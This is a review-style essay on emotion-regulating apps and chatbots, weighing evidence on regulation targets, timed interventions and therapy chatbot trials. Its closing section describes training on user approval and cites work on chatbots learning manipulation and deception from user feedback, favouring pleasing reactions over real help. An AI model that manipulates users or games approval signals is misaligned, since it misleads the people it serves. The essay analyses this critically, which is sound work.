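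All three studies compared people who already differed in how accepting they were, so they don't show what happens when an app tells someone to accept a feeling. *The consequences of effortful emotion regulation when processing distressing material* describes an experiment in which acceptance led to more negative feelings a week later than suppressing emotion did, which is a reason for caution. But suppression also reduced people's responses to pleasant material.

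Research on valuing happiness suggests something similar. In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011) proposed that people who value happiness highly set a standard for their own feelings, and that their disappointment when they fall short makes them less happy. Someone who wants good grades can be disappointed and still get them, but disappointment about happiness undermines the goal itself. They expected this mainly when life is going well, because people then can't blame their circumstances for how they feel.

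In the first study, 59 women completed a survey on how much they valued happiness, with statements such as "If I don't feel happy, maybe there is something wrong with me." Among women under little stress, those who valued happiness one standard deviation more had, on average, a balance of positive to negative mood that was 0.75 standard deviations lower. Among women under high stress, the two were almost unrelated. In a second study, 69 women read a passage about the benefits of happiness, or the same passage with accurate judgement in place of happiness, and then watched a happy or sad film clip. The happy clip showed a figure skater winning a gold medal. Women who had read about happiness enjoyed it less than the others did, and they rated their disappointment in their own feelings at 3.1 on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.7. The sad clip produced no such difference.

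Only about 35 women saw the happy clip, so the experiment needed repeating, and later results have been mixed. *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, a replication study, reached the conclusion in its title. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness* surveyed Spanish women and found that valuing happiness was linked to only one of three measures of well-being, negative emotion. Culture also seems to matter. *Do people who highly value happiness tend to ruminate?* cites research in which students in Japan and Taiwan who valued happiness more had higher well-being, perhaps because they pursued it by spending time with other people.

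Pressure from others may have similar effects. In a survey of 7,443 people in 40 countries, *Perceiving societal pressure to be happy is linked to poor well-being* found that people who felt more pressure to be happy and not sad had worse well-being, especially in happier countries, though unhappy people may just notice the pressure more. Still, an app that displays a daily mood score and offers a remedy whenever it drops sets a standard for how users should feel and reminds them when they fall short. None of these studies tested such an app, but a designer could easily reduce the risk by hiding the score, or by suggesting activities that users tend to enjoy without asking them to feel happier.

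### Matching the method to the situation

Some researchers argue that a system should judge a method of regulating emotion by how well it suits the circumstances, an idea they call strategy-situation fit. In the best-known version, fit depends on whether the situation can be controlled. If nobody can change it, as with a friend's terminal illness, a person can only change how they think about it. But if it can be changed, rethinking it may remove the motivation to do so. PAIR's default rules for mild feelings follow this idea.

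Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013), in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*, measured how good 170 people were at rethinking, how severe their recent stress had been and how much of it they could control. People who were better at rethinking had less depression than others when their stress was uncontrollable, but more when it was controllable.

Haines, Gleeson and colleagues (2016), in *The Wisdom to Know the Difference*, followed this up in daily life. They prompted 74 young adults about ten times a day for a week to report how much they had rethought things and how much control they'd had. How often people used rethinking overall didn't predict their well-being. But people who used it more when they had less control reported less depression, anxiety and stress, while people who used it more when they had more control reported more. The Association for Psychological Science,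 in *Individuals' Well-Being Linked With When and How They Manage Emotions*, noted that the study couldn't show which caused which.

The finding did not replicate in a larger study. Willroth, Young and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with 285 American adults and published their methods and predictions in advance. *Preregistered Direct Replication and Extension of "The Wisdom to Know the Difference"* found no evidence that strategy-situation fit predicted well-being, even after accounting for other factors that might have hidden an effect. The team included Troy and Mauss from the 2013 study, so it was unlikely to be biased against the idea.

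Other studies offer little support for matching the strategy to the situation. *Strategy-situation fit as currently operationalized in daily life may not explain variance* reanalysed 12 datasets covering 1,511 people, mostly psychology students, to test a related rule: distract yourself from intense feelings and rethink mild ones. People who followed it were no better off. A smaller study, by Leslie-Miller, Joormann and Quinn (2024) in *Coping Flexibility*, supported the version based on control, using 409 diary entries from 75 students. On unusually stressful days when students had little control, those who used more emotion-focused coping, which includes humour and acceptance as well as rethinking, felt less depressed. When they had a great deal of control, those who used more emotion-focused coping felt more depressed. But the pattern disappeared on ordinary days, and the researchers had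 not preregistered their analysis, so the large preregistered study that found no support deserves more weight.

Designers therefore have little reason to expect that assigning a fixed method to each kind of situation will improve users' well-being. But the failed replication did not test whether calming down makes people less likely to fix a particular problem, and some experiments suggest it can. Ford and Troy (2019) review studies in which people who used rethinking to reduce their outrage accepted more unfair offers in an economic game, and people who used it to reduce fear took bigger risks in another game. Accepting an unfair offer isn't always a mistake, because refusing it in games of this kind can leave both players with nothing. But it can hurt the person who accepts if the other person learns that unfair offers work. Ford and Troy also cite evidence that people who play down a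 partner's aggression may be more likely to stay in an abusive relationship.

### An unsafe workplace under three targets

Suppose a warehouse packer tells a mood app on Tuesday night that she is furious. Her supervisor has taken the safety guard off a conveyor to speed up the line, and last week the conveyor caught a colleague's sleeve. The app estimates her mood at −3 on the same scale as before.

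If the target is higher valence, the app will try whatever has cheered her up before. It might remind her that her supervisor is under pressure too, or suggest slow breathing. By bedtime she is at 0, and the app records a success although the conveyor still has no guard. If she wrote a complaint, she would probably feel worse for the next hour and better only several weeks later, after the repair. An app that checks her mood an hour after each action would therefore count the complaint as a failure. It could calm her every night for a month and record 30 successes, and the unguarded conveyor could still injure her the next day.

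A second possible target is an emotion that matches the facts. The app would need to know whether the guard is really missing, why, and how dangerous that is, but it has only her account. If a mechanic removed the guard for ten minutes with the line switched off, she has misunderstood and the app should help her see that. If her account is right, some anger is appropriate, but there is no formula for deciding whether −3 is the right amount. Current systems are also poor at judging how strong a feeling is, as PAIR's results showed.

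Taken literally, this target also has the odd consequence that the app should make some people feel worse. A cheerful colleague at the same conveyor who hasn't noticed the missing guard has the wrong emotion for the facts. It would be alarming if the app adjusted his mood until he was angry enough. Telling him about the guard would be a kindness, and an app can give people accurate information like this while leaving the emotion to them.

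A third target is to help the user with whatever she says she wants, so the app doesn't have to decide how angry a person in her position ought to be. If the packer wants the guard back without losing her job, she might use her anger to write the complaint tonight and then want to be calm when she meets the supervisor on Thursday. If she wants to sleep, a breathing exercise at eleven at night is the right help, and the complaint can wait until morning.

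This target can also fail, because she may not know what she wants, or she may want to humiliate the supervisor. Her goal may also change with her mood. Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* draws on the view that emotions help people decide what to do by making them more aware of their values. If that is right, and the app calms the packer before asking about her goals, she may say that she doesn't mind about the guard after all. The app should therefore ask before it tries to change how she feels, and store her answer.

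Of the three, the user's stated goal is the best default. It lets the user correct the system, and it allows for relief when she wants it. The goal should still be checked against the facts, because one based on a misunderstanding won't serve her. Neither the default nor the check helps much if someone else, such as an employer who pays for the app, actually sets the goal.

### The case against empathetic chatbots

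Curry and Cercas Curry, a philosopher and a computing researcher, go further and argue that emotional regulation has no place in conversational AI. They object to chatbots that soothe unpleasant emotions and amplify pleasant ones to keep users engaged. Their argument depends on what regulating emotions well requires.

Soothing someone's anger implies that they would be better off less angry, and validating it implies that they are right to be angry. Either way, the helper has made a judgement about whether the emotion is warranted. Curry and Cercas Curry list several ways in which an emotion can fall short:

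- It may not fit its object, as when someone fears water that poses no danger.
- It may fit but rest on bad reasons. Tsunamis are dangerous, but a person who fears them because they supposedly cause genetic mutations is being unreasonable.
- It may be justified but unwise, such as showing anger at a man with a gun.
- It may be morally objectionable, as when someone enjoys another person's pain.

Pleasant emotions can go wrong in the same ways. A chatbot that amplifies a woman's pride in her nephew's maths result makes a mistake if he cheated. A good friend also considers the person's character. They may encourage the anger of someone who rarely stands up for herself, and play down the pride of someone arrogant, even if he has earned it this time. Curry and Cercas Curry argue that a chatbot can't make these judgements because it doesn't understand the emotion, and that no one can hold it responsible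 when it gets them wrong. They fear that widespread use of such chatbots would reduce happiness to the absence of unpleasant feelings.

The claim about understanding has held up least well, as PAIR's valence estimates suggest. But a chatbot can correctly recognize the packer's anger and still not know whether the guard is missing. A friend on the phone wouldn't know either, but a friend has known her for years, can ask around, and has to live with the consequences of bad advice.

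A chatbot can also avoid most of the judgement by acknowledging a feeling without endorsing it, for example by saying "That sounds frightening" rather than "You're right to be frightened." The research on acceptance suggests that people can acknowledge a feeling without first deciding whether it is justified, so a chatbot could presumably help them do so. Some users will hear any sympathetic reply as agreement, but acknowledgement gives designers an option between soothing people and ignoring how they feel.

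### When relief is the point

The best reply to Curry and Cercas Curry is that some people's distress gives them no useful information. A man who has panic attacks in supermarkets feels intense fear where there is no danger. A woman with depression may wake up hopeless when nothing has gone wrong. Asking what such a feeling is for can waste time and may make the feeling worse, and relief is a good goal.

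*Computer says "No"* allows for this exception. By its tests, a phobia of water is unfitting and unreasonable, and Curry and Cercas Curry accept that validating emotions may help in psychotherapy chatbots. Farina also allows that software could help people in health settings who can't control the intensity of an emotion. Depression also impairs the skills people would otherwise use to help themselves. Massarwe and Cohen describe people with depression as inflexible regulators, who find it hard to judge what a situation demands, choose a method to suit it, and notice when the method isn't working. Since use of AI for support rises with distress, this exception may cover a large share of the users who matter most here.

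Even for these users, higher valence in the next hour can be the wrong target. Therapists often treat phobias with exposure, in which patients stay with what they fear until they learn that nothing terrible happens. This makes them more frightened at first. An app that distracted the man every time he felt afraid in a supermarket would score better that day but might leave him just as afraid of supermarkets.

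The harder problem is telling the two kinds of distress apart. "I feel sick with dread before every shift" could come from someone with an anxiety disorder or from the packer, and a person can have both an anxiety disorder and an unsafe job. Asking users how much control they have doesn't settle which kind of distress it is, because hopelessness is part of depression. A depressed user may sincerely report that nothing can be done about a problem that one phone call would fix, and a system that relied on that answer would help them put up with the problem.

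The opposite mistake is likely when the cause of someone's distress is real but hard for an outsider to see. Ford and Troy describe a study of Latino people in which often trying to rethink their situation was associated with more symptoms of depression among those who perceived a lot of racial oppression, and fewer among those who perceived little. The study can't establish cause, but one explanation is that, for the first group, rethinking amounted to denying something true. A chatbot that treated their distress as distorted thinking would be denying it too.

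To judge whether a feeling is a response to a real problem, a system can ask when the feeling occurs, whether it goes away once the problem is fixed, and whether the user, when calm, still thinks it was justified. For example, dread that appears only before shifts on one conveyor is more likely to be about the conveyor than dread that also appears on holiday. These questions take days to answer, but someone having a panic attack needs help immediately. The system can offer relief first and return to the cause the next day, as long as it doesn't treat the relief as proof that there was no real problem.

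## Which interventions help, and for how long

A system that has estimated a user's emotional state and has a target for it still needs a way to change how the user feels. It might suggest another way to see a problem, send a breathing exercise at a stressful moment or, in a few patients, stimulate the brain. Researchers have tested these methods against very different alternatives, which makes the results hard to compare. A method can look much more effective when compared with a waiting list, whose members get nothing for several weeks, than when compared with another treatment. Many studies also take their last measurement when the intervention ends, and some measure only a few minutes after it starts.

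Researchers usually report a standardized effect size, written d or g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means that the average person who used a method did better than about 64% of the people who didn't use it.

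### Strategies tested in experiments

Most evidence on regulation strategies comes from experiments in which researchers tell people how to handle a feeling, often while showing them something upsetting. *Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons and sorted them by Gross's process model. In the table, a positive number means the strategy changed people's emotions in the intended direction.

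| What people did | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Took another perspective | 0.45 |
| Rethought the event | 0.36 |
| Hid their expression | 0.32 |
| Distracted themselves | 0.27 |
| Rethought their own emotional response | 0.23 |
| Tried not to feel the emotion | −0.04 |
| Tried not to think about the event | −0.12 |
| Concentrated on the feeling or its cause | −0.26 |

The result for hiding an expression is easy to misread because Webb and colleagues counted outward behaviour as an emotional outcome, alongside reported feelings and bodily responses. People who kept a straight face therefore changed one of the outcomes just by following the instruction. Trying not to feel the emotion had no effect. An app that used facial expressions to measure its success could similarly record a blank face as relief.

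Averaging across Gross's broad families loses much of this detail. Strategies that direct attention had an average effect of 0.00 because distraction helped and concentration made things worse. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of age-related differences in instructed emotion regulation success* included only distraction from that family and found an effect of 0.25, close to the earlier figure for distraction. It also found 0.36 for rethinking and 0.26 for altering the response. With 19 users, PAIR's study had little chance of detecting the small differences between the better strategies.

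Experiments like these typically measure feelings within the same session, so they show that rethinking a situation can weaken an emotion, but not that the benefit lasts for days. They also mostly concern emotions, not moods. *Cognitive reappraisal is more effective for regulating emotions* (2025) reports two studies in which rethinking worked better on emotions than on moods, while distraction showed no such difference. This is probably because a man who is angry at his brother can reconsider what his brother meant, but a man who has been irritable all week at nothing in particular has no event to reconsider.

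### When someone else suggests the strategy

An AI system can't rethink a problem on the user's behalf. Like a friend, it can only offer a new interpretation, which the user may not accept. In *How to Improve Others' Emotions*, Jurkiewicz, McGarrigle and Oveis (2023) tested how well this works between people. They put 242 students on video calls in pairs of strangers. In each pair, one student described something stressful for six minutes while the other tried to help.

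The researchers planned an experiment in which they told some helpers to increase their partners' positive emotions, told others to reduce negative ones, and gave the rest neither goal. The instructions changed neither the helpers' goals nor their methods, so the researchers instead analysed what the helpers had chosen to do, which means the results are correlations. When helpers reported offering more new interpretations, their partners felt somewhat more positive emotion (a correlation of .24) and somewhat less negative emotion (−.22). Ratings by trained observers who watched the recordings gave similar results, so the pattern doesn't depend on the helpers' own reports. Accepting a partner's feelings had no measurable direct effect on those feelings.

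Feeling cared for and understood had a much stronger correlation with positive emotion (.64). Part of that correlation may be an artefact, because the same person rated both at the end of the call, and people in a good mood tend to rate others more favourably. Helpers seemed more caring and understanding both when they offered new interpretations and when they accepted the other person's feelings. A chatbot that offers a better way to see a problem may therefore help partly because the user notices the effort, regardless of how good the idea is.

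These results look more favourable to rethinking than those of the survey by Walker and colleagues, in which encouraging a partner to rethink things did not predict a happier relationship. But the two studies measured different outcomes. Advice that cheers up a stranger during a six-minute call could become irritating when it comes from a spouse every evening, and a chatbot that someone uses daily might be more like the spouse than the stranger.

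Another experiment, *Close to the teacher, believe in the teaching*, compared graduate students who regulated their own feelings with students who had another person's help. Students with help rated how pleasant they felt at 5.5 on average when they used rethinking and 4.6 when they hid their expression. Without help, the averages were 4.8 and 3.9. The choice of strategy made a larger difference (0.9 points) than help did (0.7 points). The study also examined how close students were to their teachers, and a machine may not have a trusted teacher's influence.

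### How a just-in-time intervention works

A friend on a video call already knows that the other person is upset. A just-in-time intervention has to decide for itself when to offer help. van Genugten, Thong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*, describe the standard framework for building one, which has six parts. One of the systems they reviewed aims to reduce rumination, the habit of going over the same distressing thoughts again and again, in people with depression. It shows how the parts fit together:

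- The long-term goal is less rumination.
- The short-term goal is to interrupt the thoughts as they happen.
- The options are messages and exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy.
- The information used to choose among them is whether the user has had a stressful event in the past three hours, whether it started rumination, what kind of event it was, and whether the user is free or busy with something such as driving.
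- The decision points are five short questionnaires a day.
- The decision rule sends help only if an event started rumination and the user is free, and it matches the exercise to the kind of event.

Just-in-time adaptive interventions follow rules for when to offer users an exercise. The rules allow the system to do nothing, which spares users some unnecessary interruptions. But a search in August 2023 found only five mental health systems whose developers called them just-in-time adaptive interventions. Van Genugten and colleagues concluded that evidence supported the exercises these systems offered, but not the rules for when to offer them.

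*Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises* (Oba, Takano and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Japanese trial that used stress ratings to choose which exercise to recommend. Eight adults rated their stress from 0 to 100 three times a day. A score below 40 led to no recommendation, 40 to 59 to a breathing video, 60 to 79 to a mindfulness video, and 80 or more to a muscle relaxation video. The researchers acknowledge that they chose these rules somewhat arbitrarily.

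Participants' average stress rating fell from 48.0 just before an exercise to 42.1 just after it. But people who have just spent several minutes on a relaxation exercise know they are expected to feel calmer, and the trial had no comparison group that sat quietly for the same time. Oba and colleagues started the exercises on randomly chosen days, between one and two weeks into the study, and stress across the group fell after the start, which makes a coincidence less likely. The pattern was less clear for individual participants, and the trial ended after 28 days.

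#### Randomizing each prompt

Researchers can get a better answer from a micro-randomized trial. In an ordinary trial, they assign each person at random to receive the help or not. In a micro-randomized trial, the system makes a new random choice every time a person qualifies for help, perhaps hundreds of times in a month. If Yₜ₊₁ is the person's next stress rating, the effect of a prompt is

average Yₜ₊₁ after a prompt − average Yₜ₊₁ when the system withheld one.

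Suppose the presenter's app detects 40 stressful moments in a month and sends a breathing exercise at a random half of them. Her stress initially averages 70 out of 100 in both halves. Two hours later, it averages 50 if the app sent the exercise and 54 if it didn't. Her stress fell by 20 points after the exercise, but it would have fallen by 16 anyway, so the exercise reduced it by only 4. Her sister's phone calls no longer bias the estimate, because they are as likely to come when the app withholds the exercise as when it sends it.

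*A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* (Elmer, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) reports a micro-randomized trial with 25 people who were waiting for psychotherapy. Over 18 days, they completed 2,689 questionnaires and received 377 prompts, about 15 each, which encouraged them to seek support from people they knew. The trial mainly tested whether such a system was feasible. Even a large micro-randomized trial would measure only the short-term effect of a single prompt. Researchers still need a comparison group that gets no prompts to find out whether a month of them leaves people better off.

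### Whether timed prompts improve mental health

von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr (2025), in *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions*, combined trials that had such comparison groups. They included 23 studies with 2,563 participants, though only eight of the systems adapted to the user's momentary state. The others were simpler, and at least one just sent its help at fixed times. The average benefit over the comparison groups was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.26. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant ended up better off than about 56% of the comparison group, where no effect would give 50%.

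The benefit was statistically significant against other interventions (0.16) but not against usual treatment. Only seven studies used usual treatment as the comparison, so the lack of significance may reflect too little data. The review rated only one of the 23 studies as having a low risk of bias, and most of the others had problems with how closely participants followed the programme.

Nine studies followed people for one to six months after the intervention, and von Lützow and colleagues report that benefits were still present. For interventions shorter than six weeks, they give a follow-up effect of 0.71, nearly five times the average effect at the end of the interventions. It would be strange if prompts helped much more after they had stopped. The confidence interval is also wide, from 0.18 to 1.24. For its other research questions, the review excluded comparisons of people with their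 own earlier scores, but it kept them for the question of how long effects last. If the 0.71 comes from such comparisons, it includes any recovery that would have happened without the app. The 0.71 is therefore weak evidence that brief prompts have a large and lasting benefit.

#### No change by the next check-in

*Optimizing just-in-time adaptive interventions for interpersonal distress* (Jaremba, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2026) looked at what happens straight after a prompt in 77 people, mostly students in London, who had scored above the clinical threshold for depression or anxiety. Four times a day, an app asked about their mood, stress and how other people were treating them. After five days, it began to offer help whenever one of several scores was unusually far from the person's own average, such as when someone felt more criticised than usual. One group received a short mindfulness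 exercise, and the other received questions that encouraged them to think about their own and the other person's point of view (mentalization).

The researchers compared scores at the moment of the prompt with scores at the next check-in, about two hours later, across 1,169 episodes. Every effect was smaller than 0.06 in either direction, and none was statistically significant. This is especially discouraging because the app sent prompts at unusually bad moments. Scores at such moments tend to improve by themselves, so even a useless prompt should often have seemed to work. Averaging may have hidden some of that improvement, since a prompt sent after someone felt criticized also counted in the results for stress and mood.

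Both groups nonetheless had fewer symptoms by the end of the trial, with moderate to large improvements. Jaremba and colleagues suggest that the exercises may work through repeated practice, or that any immediate relief had faded within two hours. The second explanation would fit the Japanese trial, which found less stress within minutes of an exercise. But the London trial had no untreated group and admitted only people with high scores, so their average would probably have fallen anyway. The researchers also mention expectation as a possible cause of the improvement.

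Participants ignored 79.3% of the prompts, so most had no chance to help. The app recorded 5,892 occasions for help, about three per person per day. People were more likely to ignore a prompt when they were in a good mood, presumably because they didn't need it, but also when they were more stressed or felt more criticised. They were more likely to accept one when several of their scores crossed thresholds at once. The paper concludes that people use these exercises mainly when they are distressed enough to want help but can still concentrate on it. Severely stressed people may need a simpler exercise than answering four questions about other people's intentions.

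Predicting distress more accurately would therefore solve only part of the problem. The researchers also built a model to forecast whether someone would be highly distressed at the next check-in. Its AUROC was .66, better than most of the sensor models in *EmoPhone*, though it had the advantage of using people's own answers. High current stress was one of its strongest predictors of high distress, but it also made people less likely to open the exercise.

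### Systems linked to the body

Wearable sensors can spare users from filling out questionnaires. Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MEM-STRESS*, cite a four-week workplace study in which sensor-triggered prompts led people to complete more exercises than scheduled prompts did, but did not reduce stress significantly more. Their own study used sensor data to give a chatbot topics to discuss with users, rather than to decide when to prompt them.

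MEM-STRESS is a web chatbot connected to an Oura Ring, which records sleep, heart rate, activity and other measures. It handles about 160 measurements a day in three layers. The first is a complete archive, which the chatbot never reads directly. The second describes in words how each measure differs from the person's average. In the third, a language model combines those descriptions with a summary of earlier conversations and offers tentative interpretations. If the presenter had slept badly before her talk, the chatbot could bring it up without her mentioning it.

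Sixty adults from a university community used one of two chatbots every other day for four weeks. Half used MEM-STRESS, and half used a version that remembered only past conversations. Both taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, including ways to calm the body, tolerate distress and deal with other people. Participants completed an average of 12.9 of the 13 scheduled sessions, perhaps partly because they were paid 60 euros.

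| Perceived stress (0 to 40) | Before the study | After 12 sessions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ring data | 23.9 | 20.5 | −14.2% |
| Without ring data | 22.4 | 21.6 | −3.6% |

The difference was not statistically significant, though it looks large, and Shimgekar and colleagues say their hypothesis was not confirmed. Over 12 sessions, the ring group's stress fell by an estimated 2.3 points more, with a confidence interval from 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less. The ring group also started with higher stress, so it had further to fall. The researchers did not assign people at random. Participants responded to different flyers, one of which invited them to try a smart ring, so the groups may have differed in their enthusiasm for gadgets.

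People's feelings improved during conversations with both chatbots. At the start of the study, valence (how pleasant their feelings were) rose by about 0.5 points on a nine-point scale with the chatbot that used ring data and 0.8 points with the one that didn't, but the difference was not significant. Heart rates in the ring group were about four beats a minute lower during conversations than in the hours before and after. The researchers don't attribute this to the conversations, and it could just be because people sit down to use a chatbot.

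The ring data did change what people talked about and how personal the chatbot seemed. The chatbot mentioned physical activity in 71.8% of sessions and sleep in 68.0%, and 44.4% of its users praised its personalization, compared with 14.3% in the other group. As with PAIR, a chatbot that seems to understand users doesn't necessarily reduce their stress. Bodily data also came up in some sessions where users had reported little stress, which might give them something new to worry about. The study excluded people with a mental health diagnosis, so it doesn't show how the chatbot would affect them.

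#### A false heartbeat

Other devices work through bodily signals rather than conversation. EmotionCheck, a wristband that Costa and colleagues described in 2016, vibrates gently like a slow heartbeat. People judge how anxious they are partly by how fast their heart seems to beat, so a slower beat on the wrist may make them feel calmer. In an experiment with 67 people, the false slow heartbeat helped reduce anxiety.

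The method needs no conversation and very little attention, so it could help the highly stressed people who ignored the prompts in London. But one experiment can't show whether the wristband would still work after a month, when the wearer has noticed that it beats slowly even during exercise.

#### Stimulation triggered by symptoms

The most direct and most invasive method is an implanted device that stimulates the brain. In 2021 Scangos and colleagues reported using one to treat a woman whose severe depression had not improved with other treatments. They first identified a pattern of brain activity that accompanied her symptoms and a place in the brain where electrical stimulation relieved them. They then implanted a device that stimulated that place when it detected the pattern. Her depression improved quickly, and the improvement lasted.

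This case shows that the whole loop can run inside one person's head, with a trigger fitted to that person. A single case can't show how often the treatment would work, or how much of her recovery came from the stimulation rather than from expectation and the intensive care she received. Because the treatment requires surgery, it is also limited to people with severe illness who have few other options.

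Researchers are also trying to steer brain activity without surgery. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses scalp electrodes to guide an image generator toward pictures that produce a chosen brain response, but its work on emotion regulation relied on people's own ratings instead.

### Therapy chatbots

Chatbots are much easier to deliver than implants, and researchers have tested them on many more people. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 randomized trials of chatbots that generate their own replies. The chatbots reduced problems such as depression, anxiety and stress compared with groups that had no chatbot, with an average effect size of 0.30. The review reports 6,314 participants, but the trial sample sizes it lists add up to 2,375, so the larger figure probably includes many people more than once.

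The average is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.59, so the true average could be close to zero. Results also varied so much between trials that, by the review's estimate, the true effect in a new but similar setting could lie anywhere from −0.85, a large harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit. When each outcome was averaged separately, the effect was statistically significant for depression (0.49) but not for anxiety (0.43), negative mood (0.28) or stress (0.10).

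The reviewers judged none of the 14 trials to have a low risk of bias. They also found signs that highly statistically significant results were about 3.5 times more likely to be published than others. Only seven of the 44 effects in the analysis came from comparisons with follow-up assessments, so for most of these chatbots, it is unknown whether the benefit lasted beyond the trial.

#### The Therabot trial

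In the best-known trial, published in 2025, Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a generative chatbot that researchers built for therapy. They assigned 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot or a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen after four weeks by about 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. The effect size for depression was about 0.85 to 0.9, nearly three times the average in the meta-analysis.

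Part of that size comes from comparing Therabot with a waiting list. By the eighth week, people still waiting had improved by more than half as much as Therabot's users. People on a waiting list know they are missing the treatment and may put off other steps until it arrives. The trial gives good reason to think Therabot is better than waiting, but it can't show that Therabot is better than a workbook, another app or regular calls from a volunteer.

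It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts once people stop using Therabot. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) describes a four-week programme with a follow-up at eight weeks, while Zhang and colleagues list the treatment itself as lasting eight weeks. If participants could still talk to Therabot in the second month, the eight-week scores reflect continued use rather than a benefit that lasted after use ended.

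#### Chatbots against simpler exercises

Vannoy and colleagues describe a large recent experiment with a stricter comparison, in which 2,936 Americans talked either to a neutral chatbot or to one of four that led a structured conversation, for example about gratitude or about what gives life meaning. In the short term, the structured conversations improved mood, life satisfaction and sense of meaning, and reduced anxiety. People who started out anxious or low benefited too. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the difference must have come from the content of the conversation, not the novelty of talking to a chatbot.

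It is less clear whether a chatbot adds anything to the exercise it delivers. Vannoy and colleagues report one study in which talking with an AI improved people's well-being more than writing journal entries on similar topics. PAIR's study lacked this comparison. When someone wrote something negative, the chatbot replied in slightly more positive language, and the person's own words gradually became more positive. But a second set of studies found that gratitude and self-affirmation exercises left people feeling similar with or without a chatbot. Those studies didn't measure how people felt beforehand, so the exercises may have worked equally well either way or not at all. Zhang and colleagues also report that a chatbot called Philobot was no better at building resilience than reading self-help material.

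Dropout can make long-term results look better than they are, because people who find an app useless or upsetting tend to leave, and those who remain usually speak well of it. In a study of young adults with psychotic disorders, those still using a chatbot at three months reported less loneliness and more social confidence. Researchers can address this problem by following up with everyone they enrolled and including the people who left in the results, though that is harder and more expensive.

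### Teaching a skill or supplying comfort

Interventions can comfort people, which makes them feel better now, or teach them a skill they can use later without help. Suppose the presenter's chatbot tells her on Wednesday night that she'll be fine and keeps her company until she falls asleep. That may be what she needs, but before her next talk she'll need the chatbot again. If it teaches her to slow her breathing and to prepare for the question she fears most, she may manage the next talk on her own.

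In the chatbot meta-analysis, comfort seems to help more than information or training. Social chatbots, which mainly offered company or emotional support, had an average effect of 0.77, while task-oriented chatbots, which gave information, led exercises or taught specific skills, had almost no effect. The difference was statistically significant and by far the strongest pattern the reviewers found.

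But the task-oriented group is a poor stand-in for chatbots that teach therapy skills. By the review's definition, it covers any chatbot that helps with a task, and the 14 trials include chatbots that explained anaesthesia to surgical patients, helped older people through the consent process for knee surgery, and gave students practice in speaking English. A chatbot can explain an anaesthetic well without making the patient less nervous about the operation. The comparison is also between separate trials, so the two kinds of chatbot served different people with different problems. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a depressed person would do better with comfort or with a course in managing low mood.

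There is better evidence that people can learn to regulate their emotions. *The effects of mindfulness-based interventions on emotion regulation/dysregulation* combined trials in people with mental health conditions. People who received mindfulness training rethought situations to manage their feelings more than control groups did (an effect of 0.65 across six comparisons) and had less trouble managing their emotions overall (0.54 across nine). They did not clearly change how often they hid their feelings. These results show that training can change people's habits, but not that a chatbot can provide it as well as a human teacher.

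None of these studies randomly assigned some people to a chatbot that teaches skills and others to one that only comforts. The chatbot meta-analysis could not have included such a trial, because it excluded studies in which both groups used a chatbot. MEM-STRESS taught skills in both groups, and the London trial compared one exercise with another. Zhang and colleagues mention a study in which older adults benefited about as much from talking to a chatbot as from mindfulness, but that study had only 12 participants and no random assignment, so a large difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

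A useful trial would compare two chatbots that are equally warm and take up equal amounts of the user's time. Otherwise, one might get better results just because it seems more caring, since feeling understood goes along with feeling better. One chatbot would teach a skill and have the user practise it, while the other would listen and reassure. After a month, the researchers would take both away and keep measuring outcomes for several more months, including how people cope with new problems. The reassuring chatbot might well get better results during the first month. If the people who learned a skill did better once the chatbots had gone, researchers who stopped measuring on the last day of treatment would have reached the wrong conclusion about which chatbot helped more.

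## What systems learn from users' reactions

A system that learns while people use it usually gets feedback within minutes, from a rating, a mood report or the fact that the user kept talking. Researchers can take months to find out whether a chatbot helped someone. The quick feedback changes p, the loop's rule for choosing actions, so that actions that drew a good reaction become more likely, whether or not they helped the user.

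### Training on approval

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then adjust it using people's opinions of its replies. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a paid rater picks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any reply a score.
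3. Developers adjust the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring replies more often.

If two replies score r₁ and r₂, a reward model typically predicts that a share 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)) of raters will prefer the first. If the first scores one point higher, that share is about 73%. The scores reflect only what raters think of a reply when they read it. If a message like the presenter's comes up in training, a stranger compares two possible replies to it without ever learning how the talk went.

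After release, a company can also train a chatbot on its users' reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons this appeals to companies: the data are free, satisfied users are good for business, and the chatbot can adapt to each person.

The simplest reaction is a thumbs-up, which users tend to give just after reading a reply, when they know how it made them feel but not whether its advice will work. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues found that early ratings also overstate a chatbot's lasting appeal.

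Users' reports of their mood are closer to what a mood-management app is meant to improve, but an app that asks right after a conversation mostly measures relief. It could ask the next morning instead, though by then a good night's sleep or a call from a relative may have changed the answer.

A system that learns from time spent in an app, or from return visits, may favour relief that wears off. Someone whose problem has gone away has less reason to open the app, while someone who felt better for one evening but still has the problem will probably be back the next day.

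### Soothing and coaching over a month

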